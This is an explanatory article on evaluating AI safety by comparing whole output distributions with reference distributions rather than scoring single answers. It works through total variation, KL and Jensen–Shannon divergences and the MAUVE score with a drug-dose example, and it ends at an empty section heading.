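# Comparing whole output distributions instead of single answers in AI safety evaluation

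## Output distributions and pass/fail safety tests

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same prompt because it builds each answer piece by piece, with a random draw at every step. Its *output distribution* for a prompt gives the probability of each possible answer at fixed settings. Most of the safety tests that developers run before release mark answers one at a time as acceptable or not. Some researchers instead collect many answers and measure how far their distribution departs from a *reference distribution*, such as that of people's answers or an earlier model's. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has changed and whether the change matters.

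### How one prompt yields many answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer ends. This procedure is *sampling*. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

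$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer of $L$ tokens.

A setting called *temperature* controls how much room the draw leaves to chance. The software divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before turning it into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If the only two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has probability 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.62 at temperature 2, and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, this probability approaches 1. At exactly 0, the software always picks the top token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

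Greedy decoding should in theory give one answer per prompt, but it often gives several, so a tester who sets the temperature to 0 cannot assume that one answer is the whole distribution. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines described asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. After he switched to arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

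An output distribution is too large to write out in full, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, but it can be estimated from samples. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) fix the prompt and the settings and run the model $N$ times in separate sessions with no earlier context. If answer $i$ appears $n_i$ times, its estimated probability is $n_i/N$. Taking a single answer from each of two models is a poor way to compare them because, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, any difference between the two answers could be due to chance.

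### Pass/fail tests and judges

*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, states the per-answer view most plainly. According to the guide, a safety evaluation is essentially meant to answer the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The input may be a harmful request, such as one for self-harm instructions, or an innocent one where a bad answer could hurt someone, such as a question about the dose of a drug. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of such evaluations.

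Testers apply this view in a *pass/fail test*. They choose a fixed list of prompts, collect the model's answers, mark each answer acceptable or not, and report the share that fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed evaluations as one of three approaches. The other two are monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors stress-test the model.

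Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers usually use a *judge*, a model or classifier that labels or scores each answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes the main options. Purpose-built classifiers, such as Meta's LlamaGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian, label an answer safe or unsafe and give a risk category. A general language model can also judge answers by following written instructions, though many researchers have reported that such judges are unreliable.

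Some judges return a number, called a *behaviour score*, instead of a label. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a judge that rates harmfulness at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count any score of 0.75 or higher as harmful. This cut-off reduces the score to a pass or a fail, so a model whose answers drift from 0 to 0.5 still passes every time.

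Most tests take one answer per prompt, so they can miss variation in a model's answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for copyrighted content produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so a tester who asked once could have recorded any of the three.

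For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the instability comes from the judge. When Larsen replaced one judge with another, the share of prompts with inconsistent labels for this model fell from 32% to 27.3%. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest systems.

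Angell and colleagues distinguish between varying the prompts and sampling repeated answers to the same prompt. Safety tests have mostly focused on the first. Sampling one answer to each of a thousand prompts is a fair way to estimate the average failure rate over the list, given a good judge, but a bad way to learn which prompts are risky. To identify those prompts, a tester needs the *query risk*, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. This can be so low that harm appears only after thousands of samples.

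### Making answers comparable

To compare distributions, a researcher has to decide when two answers count as the same. Requiring identical wording is too strict. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a medical question with "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" one time and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" another. The two sentences make the same recommendation but have different probabilities. If every wording counts as a separate outcome, two samples of long answers from the same model may have no outcomes in common.

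One remedy is to sort answers into a few outcome types. Garcia-Lorite and Merino did this by hand and warn that the sorting is part of the measurement and needs its own validation. The pass/fail test then summarizes the output distribution by adding up the probabilities of all the types that count as failures.

The other remedy is an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed from a text so that similar texts lie close together. A separate model, trained for the purpose, usually does the computing, and the list commonly runs to hundreds or thousands of numbers. To compare two answers $y$ and $y'$ with embeddings $e(y)$ and $e(y')$, Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity,

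$$s(y, y') = \frac{e(y) \cdot e(y')}{\lVert e(y) \rVert \, \lVert e(y') \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as the directions part. An embedding spares the researcher from choosing outcome types in advance, at the price of a strong assumption, namely that distance between the lists follows difference in meaning. If the embedding places a safe dose and a lethal dose of a drug at almost the same point, no comparison built on it will tell them apart easily. Rauba and colleagues are careful on this point: when their test finds no difference, they conclude only that the chosen similarity measure shows none.

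### Three distributions under one name

Researchers use "the distribution of the model's answers" for three different objects, and a result about one may not hold for another. Here, $r(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in a test set.

- The *one-prompt distribution*, $p(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of each answer to a single prompt. This is the output distribution as defined above.
- The *paired distribution*, $r(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of each combination of prompt and answer.
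- The *pooled distribution*, $\sum_x r(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of each answer over the whole test set, with no record of the prompt that produced it.

Pooling answers across prompts can hide a complete reversal of behaviour. Suppose that model A helps with every harmless request and refuses every harmful one, while model B does the opposite. If half of the requests in the test set are harmful, both models help with half of all requests and refuse the other half. Any *divergence* (a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ) between their pooled shares of help and refusal is therefore zero. A pass/fail test distinguishes the models because the judge reads each answer with its prompt and can see that only model B helps with harmful requests.

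The size of the error is easy to work out with *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The total variation between A and B is 1, the maximum, on every prompt. When both models face the same prompts, the total variation between their paired distributions is the average of these values, so it is also 1. If a share $h$ of the requests is harmful, A helps with a share $1-h$ of all requests and B with a share $h$, so the pooled total variation is $|1 - 2h|$. This is 0.8 when a tenth of the requests are harmful and 0 when half are.

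An exact swap of this kind is artificial, but partial swaps cancel in the same way. Suppose a new version of model A starts to help with 10% of the harmful requests and refuse 10% of the harmless ones. If half the requests are harmful, the pooled shares of helping and refusing stay at 50% each, but the paired total variation is 0.10.

Pooled comparisons can still be useful. The cancellation is exact only because each answer has been reduced to one of two labels. In full text, A's helpful answers might explain how to bake bread and B's how to build a bomb, and an embedding that captures the topic would place them far apart. Refusals are harder to tell apart because a stock apology has the same wording whatever the request. The paired distribution can also understate rare differences. If two models behave oppositely on one prompt in a thousand and identically on the rest, the paired total variation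 is only 0.001. Seeing the full difference requires comparing the models' output distributions on that prompt alone.

### The reference distribution

A divergence is always a distance from something, and its meaning depends on the choice of that something.

| Reference distribution | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Human answers to the same prompt | Do the model's answers vary as people's answers do? |
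| An earlier version of the model | Has an update changed the behaviour? |
| A trusted copy of the model | Does the provider serve the model it advertises? |
| The same model with one detail of the prompt altered | Does that detail, such as a loan applicant's sex, affect the answers? |
| Target probabilities that the designers set | Does each outcome come up as often as intended? |
| One correct outcome with probability 1 | How often does the model get it wrong? |

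A small distance from the reference model is reassuring only if that model behaves well, because a model that matches its predecessor exactly has all the same faults.

The reference in the last row puts all its probability on the correct response, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino note is the usual case of marking against a known right answer. A model's total variation distance from this reference is one minus its probability of answering correctly, which is its failure rate. A pass/fail test is therefore also a comparison of distributions, but someone must first judge which response is correct. Using human answers or an earlier model as the reference requires no such judgement, so the comparison alone cannot show whether a difference is an improvement or a deterioration.

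### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model for the right dose of a common drug. The model may give a full and correct answer, a partial answer (general advice without a specific dose), a refusal, or a harmful answer (a dangerous dose). Larsen's labels resemble the first three types, but his prompts all ask for something harmful, so a full answer to them is a failure. P is the old model, and Q1 and Q2 are two candidates to replace it.

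| Model | Full | Partial | Refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (old) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Q1 (more refusals) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Q2 (more harm) | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.099 | 0.011 |

Q1 replaces half of P's full answers with refusals but is exactly as dangerous as P. Q2 looks almost the same as P, but its query risk is eleven times as high. If a million people asked the question, P would give about 1,000 dangerous doses and Q2 about 11,000.

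Consider first a pass/fail test that fails only harmful answers and draws one answer from each model. P and Q1 each pass with probability 99.9%, and Q2 passes with probability 98.9%. In nearly every run all three come out clean. With $n$ independent draws, a model with query risk $r$ gives at least one harmful answer with probability

$$1 - (1 - r)^n.$$

In 100 draws, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is about 10% for P and for Q1, and 67% for Q2, so the test still has a one in three chance of missing Q2. If the tester also draws 100 answers from P for comparison, neither P nor Q2 produces a harmful answer in about 30% of trials.

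More draws help the test detect Q2, but no sample size lets it distinguish Q1 from P, because the two have the same query risk. A second test that counts refusals would easily expose the change in Q1, since in 100 draws P refuses about 10 times and Q1 about 40, but the tester has to think of refusals in advance. Combining harm and refusal into a single failure label is worse than keeping two tests. The failure rates become 0.100 for P, 0.400 for Q1 and 0.110 for Q2, so Q2's elevenfold rise in harm looks like a small fluctuation.

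Comparing the whole distributions needs no such foresight, and it detects Q1's refusals even if no one thought to test for them. But it ranks the two changes only by how much probability moved, not by which outcomes it moved to. The total variation distance from P is 0.30 for Q1 and only 0.01 for Q2. To rank the changes by importance, someone has to decide how bad each outcome is. Garcia-Lorite and Merino define an expected loss, $\sum_i p_i C_i$, where $C_i$ is the cost of outcome $i$. If full and partial answers have zero cost, moving from P to Q1 adds 0.30 times the cost of a refusal, and moving from P to Q2 adds 0.01 times the cost of a harmful answer. Q2 is therefore the worse replacement whenever the cost of a harmful answer is more than thirty times that of a refusal. Most people would put an answer that gives a potentially fatal dose above that threshold, but they might not if the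 dose would only leave a headache untreated.

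## KL divergence and MAUVE

In the drug-dose example, the change to Q1 was thirty times as large as the change to Q2 when measured by total variation. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 adds as much to total variation as a rise from 0.500 to 0.510, although the first makes an outcome eleven times as common and the second barely changes how common it is. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or *KL divergence*, does not single out Q2 either, even though it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The same is true of MAUVE, a popular score for comparing a model's text with human text, which combines many KL divergences into one number.

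### KL divergence in both directions

For a model's output distribution $Q$ and a reference distribution $P$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over answers drawn from $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The average is never negative and has no upper limit.

Swapping the two distributions gives $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, which averages over the reference's answers and is usually a different number. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses the two directions to separate two faults of machine-written text. $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is large when the model often writes things that people almost never write, such as the same phrase over and over. $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is large when people often write things that the model almost never does. If a tester compares an updated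 model with the old one as the reference, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is sensitive to new behaviour and $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ to behaviour that has disappeared.

Neither direction of KL divergence measures how bad a model is. A model that always gives the full and correct dose would be the safest in the example, but also the furthest from the old model's distribution, P. Its $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is $\log(1/0.60) = 0.51$, and its $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite because it never gives the partial answers, refusals and dangerous doses that the old model sometimes gives.

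The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite if $P$ can produce even one outcome that $Q$ cannot. In principle, a language model gives every text a probability above zero, but sampling software often removes unlikely tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, for example, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.95, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, point out that this usually improves the text but is likely to make the divergence infinite when $P$ is human writing and $Q$ is the model's output, a penalty they call perhaps too harsh.

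The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

$M$ can produce any output that either distribution can. The result is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.693 nats.

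| Divergence from the old model P | Q1 (more refusals) | Q2 (more harm) | Q1 relative to Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 times |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ | 0.348 | 0.017 | 21 times |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ | 0.278 | 0.008 | 36 times |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.074 | 0.0025 | 30 times |

All four measures give the extra refusals a much higher score than the extra dangerous doses. $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is the most sensitive of the four to the dangerous doses, since their eleven-fold rise adds $0.011 \times \log 11 = 0.026$ to the sum (the lost partial answers subtract 0.010). But the logarithm compresses large ratios, and it is multiplied by the small probability 0.011. Suppose P gave a dangerous dose once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, with partial answers making up the difference. Q2 would then give dangerous doses 11,000 times as often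 as P, but $\mathrm{KL}(Q_2 \,\|\, P)$ would rise only to about 0.09, a quarter of the figure for Q1.

### Estimating KL from a model's probabilities

With four outcome types the sum is easy. With free text no one can add up every possible answer, so researchers estimate it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the usual method, which is to draw $M$ answers from $Q$, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences:

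$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{Q(y_m)}{P(y_m)}.$$

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the tester needs token log-probabilities from both models for the same text. A developer comparing two of its own models has these, but an outside auditor who receives only text does not. When there are many prompts, researchers report the KL divergence averaged over prompts. This average equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of prompt-answer pairs, so differences on separate prompts cannot cancel out as they can when answers are pooled.

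The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. In the dose example, each full answer or refusal drawn from Q2 contributes 0, each partial answer contributes −0.034, and each dangerous dose contributes 2.40. One in three samples of 100 answers contains no dangerous dose, and the estimate from those samples is about −0.01 instead of the true 0.017.

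Many training libraries use a correction that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds $P(y)/Q(y) - 1$ to each log ratio. The added term averages to zero over answers from $Q$, as long as $Q$ can produce every answer that $P$ can. With the correction, no answer can contribute a negative amount, but the estimate still lacks information about answers missing from the sample. A sample of 100 answers without a dangerous dose now gives about 0.0002, which is still far below 0.017.

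Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by making better use of each answer. At every position in a sampled answer, the plain estimator uses only the log ratio of the token that happened to come up. Theirs replaces this with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position,

$$\sum_{v} Q(v \mid y_{<t}) \log \frac{Q(v \mid y_{<t})}{P(v \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and then adds up the positions. Statisticians call this move *Rao–Blackwellization*. The estimate stays right on average and cannot be negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. It adds little computation, because a model works out its whole next-token distribution anyway in order to draw from it.

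They tested the estimators on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, before and after training it to write favourable film reviews. They used 512 short prompts and drew 4,000 continuations for each. The average divergence was 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the new one 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. Schulman's correction, in its standard form, did much worse, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model occasionally produced a hostile review to which the original model assigned a far higher probability, and the ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$ became enormous. They attribute the bias in the average to numerical instability.

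The gain could exceed these figures for rare harms. If two models differ only at the token that states the dose, the exact sum includes the dangerous dose even when no sampled answer contains it. If the harmful answer instead diverges from the sampled answers in the first sentence, the sum includes the models' difference at the token where it diverges, but not their differences later in that answer until a sample follows it past that token.

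Developers also use KL divergence in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. They subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. When Amini and colleagues used their estimator for this, repeated training runs varied less.

### Working from text alone

When the reference is human writing, $P(y)$ is unknown. A tester who has human texts and each model's log-probabilities can still rank models by $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, as Pimentel and colleagues explain. This divergence equals the average of $-\log Q(y)$ over human texts minus the entropy of human text (a measure of how varied it is). The entropy is the same for every model under test, so the average alone gives the correct ranking, though the size of each divergence stays unknown. The same average is the basis of *perplexity*,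 the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Computing $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ or the Jensen–Shannon divergence requires $P(y)$ itself.

Some researchers use a separate model to score the text that the tested model generates, a measure known as *generative perplexity*. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows that this measure combines the KL divergence from the scoring model with the entropy of the generated text. It is therefore not a divergence, and a model can improve its score by producing less varied text. A program that always prints the text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability gets the best possible score.

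A tester who has only two sets of text can't compute the KL divergence exactly, so every method replaces the true probabilities with something simpler. One method sorts answers into outcome types and counts them. Pimentel and colleagues fitted a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, to each set. Franca and Tong fit a compression program to each set and measure how many extra bits per byte it takes to compress fresh text from one set with the program fitted to the other. Each direction of this test serves as a proxy for one direction of KL. On web text, the best trained model scored 0.080 and four deliberately nonsensical text generators scored between 0.48 and 4.78.

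*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also describes estimating the ratio $Q(y)/P(y)$ by training a classifier to tell the piles apart. If the piles are equally large and the classifier gives a text a 90% chance of coming from the model, the estimated ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. Another method in the paper estimates the ratio by counting how many of each text's nearest neighbours come from each pile. Both methods work on embeddings, as does the most common method.

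### How MAUVE works

MAUVE replaces the two text distributions with two histograms and compares the histograms. Pillutla and colleagues described the steps below in 2021.

1. *Sample.* Collect texts from the reference $P$ and from the model $Q$, typically 5,000 of each.
2. *Embed.* Run every text through a language model, GPT-2 Large in the original, and keep its internal state at the last token as the embedding.
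3. *Cluster jointly.* Put all the embeddings together and group them with *k-means*, an algorithm that places $k$ centres so that each point lies close to one of them. The default is 500 clusters.
4. *Count.* Work out what share of each set falls in each cluster. This gives two histograms, $\tilde P$ and $\tilde Q$.
5. *Mix.* For each weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, form the mixture $R_\lambda = \lambda \tilde P + (1-\lambda)\tilde Q$.
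6. *Trace the curve.* Compute the KL divergence of each histogram from each mixture and plot the point
$$\left( e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P \,\|\, R_\lambda)} \right).$$
7. *Take the area.* The MAUVE score is the area under this *divergence curve*.

Mixing keeps every KL divergence finite, just as the midpoint does in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The exponential turns a divergence of 0 into a coordinate of 1 and a large divergence into a coordinate near 0. The constant $c$ only changes the scale, and the MAUVE paper recommends 5. If the histograms are identical, every point is at (1, 1) and the score is 1. At one end of the curve the mixture is all $\tilde P$ and the point reflects $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q \,\|\, \tilde P)$, and at the other end it reflects $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P \,\|\, \tilde Q)$. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the KL divergences used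 to compute the two coordinates average to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

MAUVE can be calculated for the dose example by using the four outcome types as the clusters. For Q1 at $\lambda = 1/2$, the mixture is 0.45 full answers, 0.30 partial answers, 0.249 refusals and 0.001 harmful answers. The divergences from it are 0.066 for Q1 and 0.081 for P, which gives the point (0.72, 0.67). Repeating this for all the weights and taking the area gives a MAUVE score of about 0.79 for Q1, compared with 0.999 for Q2. A tester who took the score as proof that nothing had changed would approve Q2, which gives eleven times as many dangerous doses, even though the clusters separate the harmful answers perfectly.

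The result also depends on which text is used in step 2. In the original experiments, each text was a prompt followed by its continuation, so the comparison was between distributions of prompt-continuation pairs, to the extent that a single embedding retains the prompt. If a tester embeds only the answers, the comparison pools them across prompts, and changes on different prompts can cancel out.

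### The original validation

The evidence that MAUVE tracks quality comes from models that are now outdated. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 texts per setting in three domains. GPT-2, in four sizes, continued web pages from their first 35 tokens, up to a length of 1,024 tokens. Grover, a news-writing model, wrote articles from headlines and other details, and a version of GPT-2 trained on fiction continued stories.

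"MAUVE: Measuring the Gap Between Neural Text and Human Text using Divergence Frontiers" first tested whether the score matched what researchers already believed about generated text. With nucleus sampling on web pages, the score rose with model size, from 0.878 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.915, 0.936 and 0.940 for the larger ones. It also ranked decoding methods in the expected order. Greedy decoding, which makes GPT-2 repeat itself endlessly, scored 0.02, plain sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94, whereas generative perplexity rated the greedy text above plain sampling. Longer texts scored lower, as they should, because GPT-2 tends to become less coherent as it continues. A generator designed to write nonsense with the same perplexity as human text scored 0.06 on MAUVE.

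The MAUVE paper then compared the score with human judgments. 214 crowdworkers saw pairs of continuations of up to 256 tokens and chose which was more human-like, which was more interesting and which was more sensible. The continuations came from human text and eight machine settings (four sizes of GPT-2, each with plain and nucleus sampling), and each pair of sources received 90 ratings. The rank correlation between MAUVE and the raters' ordering of the eight settings was 0.952 for human-like, 0.810 for interesting and 0.857 for sensible. For generative perplexity, the correlations were 0.810, 0.643 and 0.738.

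Two years later, Pillutla and colleagues smoothed the histograms slightly and used a stricter correlation, the lowest value they could get by moving each score up or down by one standard deviation. MAUVE's correlations fell to 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762, while those for generative perplexity did not change. With eight items, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.024, so MAUVE's lead over perplexity equals one such swap on "sensible" and two on "human-like". MAUVE also ranked the medium GPT-2 with nucleus sampling above the largest GPT-2 with plain sampling, while the raters preferred the largest.

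None of this concerned safety. The raters judged whether text read well, and a fluent set of instructions for a lethal dose reads well.

### What the clusters leave out

Pimentel and colleagues asked why MAUVE agrees so well with human judgments. Its inventors had credited the divergence curve, but nobody can compute that curve for the real text distributions. MAUVE computes it from cluster histograms instead, and the resulting curve can be very different.

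The reason is a short piece of algebra. Each text $y$ belongs to exactly one cluster $c$, so its probability is the probability of the cluster times the probability of the text within the cluster, $Q(y) = Q(c)\,Q(y \mid c)$, and likewise for $P$. The logarithm of the product splits into a sum, and the KL divergence splits with it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \underbrace{\sum_c Q(c) \log \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}}_{\text{between clusters}} + \underbrace{\sum_c Q(c) \sum_{y \in c} Q(y \mid c) \log \frac{Q(y \mid c)}{P(y \mid c)}}_{\text{within clusters}}.$$

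The second part is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. The divergence between the cluster histograms is therefore a *lower bound* on the divergence between the texts, and it ignores every difference inside a cluster. The same holds for each mixture on the divergence curve, so without sampling error, clustering can only raise a MAUVE score. Sampling error tends to lower the score in small samples. Franca and Tong note that any fixed way of turning texts into features, not just clustering, can shrink a KL divergence but never increase it.

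How much of the divergence clustering removes depends on where the cluster boundaries fall. If correct and dangerous doses land in the same cluster, that cluster contains 0.601 of P's answers and 0.611 of Q2's. The KL divergence of Q2 from P then drops by more than 98%, from 0.0165 with four answer types to 0.00025. The elevenfold rise in dangerous doses no longer shows, because they are counted together with correct doses.

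For GPT-2 the loss was severe. Pimentel and colleagues took the eight settings from the original study and compared the true probabilities that the models gave to their own texts with approximations from 5-gram models and from clusters. The 5-gram probabilities correlated strongly with the true ones, even though the 5-gram models were crude and fitted to only 5,000 texts, while the cluster probabilities correlated negatively. The cluster version estimates the divergence between text distributions so poorly that Pimentel and colleagues think "approximation" is arguably the wrong word.

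Estimates from clusters nevertheless predict human ratings better than estimates from 5-gram models. This held for all five divergences the authors computed: both directions of KL, an exponentiated version, Jensen–Shannon and MAUVE's area. Among the cluster versions, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ and Jensen–Shannon did slightly better than MAUVE's area. The authors conclude that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons", because its success comes from the clusters and the new divergence was not needed.

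That verdict on the divergence has held up, but the one on the clusters needs a correction. Pillutla and colleagues replied in 2023 with estimates that use no clusters. With well-chosen settings, the nearest-neighbour and classifier methods agreed with human judgments nearly as well as the cluster method did. The embedding, however, was essential. Even GloVe, an old method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, was good enough, but comparisons based on matching strings of words missed the known trends. Franca and Tong later found the same with newer models. MAUVE and three quite different distances ranked the models almost identically when the embedding was held fixed, but changing the embedding reordered them. A tester's time is probably better spent choosing an embedding than choosing a divergence.

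### What the clusters respond to

Pimentel and colleagues ran two tests of what information the clusters keep about a text. In the first, they labelled each cluster with the most common category among its texts and checked how well the label predicted the category of new texts. Clusters built from general web pages predicted whether a restaurant or shop review was favourable, but not who wrote a news article or what a forum post was about. Clusters built from the news articles or forum posts themselves did much better. So k-means separates texts by author or topic when that is a main difference among them, but otherwise may not. A handful of dangerous answers in a large, varied sample is unlikely to be a main difference, so k-means may not separate them from the other answers.

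The second test used 5,000 human-written web texts, half of them left alone and half damaged. Shuffling the words in each text or deleting *stopwords*, common words such as "that" and "so", raised the divergence sharply. Swapping the first halves of texts, so that each began on one subject and ended on another, also raised it. The clusters evidently carry some information about grammar and coherence.

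Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" from human text had almost no effect on the cluster-based divergences. Any reader would notice the missing articles within a sentence, but the divergences placed this text closer to intact human writing than they placed the output of the largest GPT-2. Cutting texts to a third of their length changed the scores more than removing the articles did, and the authors consider this the wrong order for a measure of quality. All the divergences ranked the types of damage in the same order, which is more evidence that the choice among them hardly matters.

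The authors see a possible advantage in this insensitivity. Good models rarely make elementary grammar mistakes, so a score that ignores them may rank good models better. But the authors also warn that someone could exploit the insensitivity to game the score. A developer who tunes a model to raise its MAUVE score has no incentive to fix anything the clusters don't capture, and can make it worse without lowering the score. In a safety test, the undetected errors could be more serious than missing articles. Swapping a safe number for a dangerous one is a smaller edit than deleting every "the", and nothing in these experiments suggests that the clusters would reflect it.

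### MAUVE in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MAUVE widely, mostly to judge synthetic text and new kinds of language model. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text in high-stakes domains, computes the original version, with GPT-2 embeddings. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing synthetic data that protects the privacy of the people in the original data, recommends publishing the number of clusters and the other settings with every score. It adds that two samples from the same distribution may not score 1, because the score depends on the sample size.

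A score therefore means little without a baseline. *GEMCo* (2026), which offers a releasable substitute for confidential counselling conversations, obtained a baseline by splitting the real conversations at random and comparing the halves. It also compared the shorter half of the real messages with the longer half, which gave a score of 0.060. That is about what Pillutla and colleagues' nonsense generator scored on the original scale. A new model version could therefore get a very low score against the old one just because it writes longer messages.

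The choice of reference text can affect a score as much as the choice of model. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) scored several models against two collections of web text, FineWeb and OpenWebText. The new model was competitive with conventional ones when scored against FineWeb, which all of them had trained on, but far behind when scored against OpenWebText. The paper attributes the difference to one conventional model's earlier training on text closer to OpenWebText. For safety testing, it is therefore better to compare an updated model with its predecessor on the same prompts than with a general collection of text.

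Much of the recent interest comes from *diffusion language models*, which start from noise or blanks and refine the whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. The exact probabilities they assign to text are usually impractical to compute, so the estimators based on log-probabilities do not apply. *ELF* (2026), which introduces one such model, uses MAUVE with ModernBERT, a newer embedding model, and reports scores of 0.827 after 32 refinement steps and 0.831 after 128.

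Franca and Tong gave MAUVE a harder test, using generators that need no training. One repeatedly prints the 400 most common tokens in order, producing the same text every time. Its generative perplexity was 19.6, better than that of eleven of the twelve trained models, but its MAUVE score was only 0.004. The other three untrained generators scored 0.010 or less on MAUVE, while the lowest-scoring trained model got 0.307. MAUVE is good at detecting wholesale changes in a model's output. Judges that read one text at a time can miss such changes, because a model that gives the same excellent answer to every prompt gets full marks each time.

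The most thorough revision of MAUVE so far drops the clusters. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, object that the MAUVE score shifts with the number of samples and clusters, and that with its usual embedding it overlooks changes near the start of a text. Their replacement uses the model's internal state at every token instead of only the last, and measures how far one collection of states must move to match the other. They reused the human ratings from 2021 with fresh samples from the same eight GPT-2 settings. With the same GPT-2 embedding, the correlation on "human-like" was 0.881 for SOL and 0.857 for MAUVE, a difference equivalent to swapping two adjacent settings in the ranking. With Dream, a newer and larger embedding model, SOL reached 0.952 and MAUVE 0.881. Eight settings of a 2019 model are weak evidence that the new distance is better, though it may well be, and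 the human ratings don't measure whether answers are harmful.

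## Optimal transport and kernel distances

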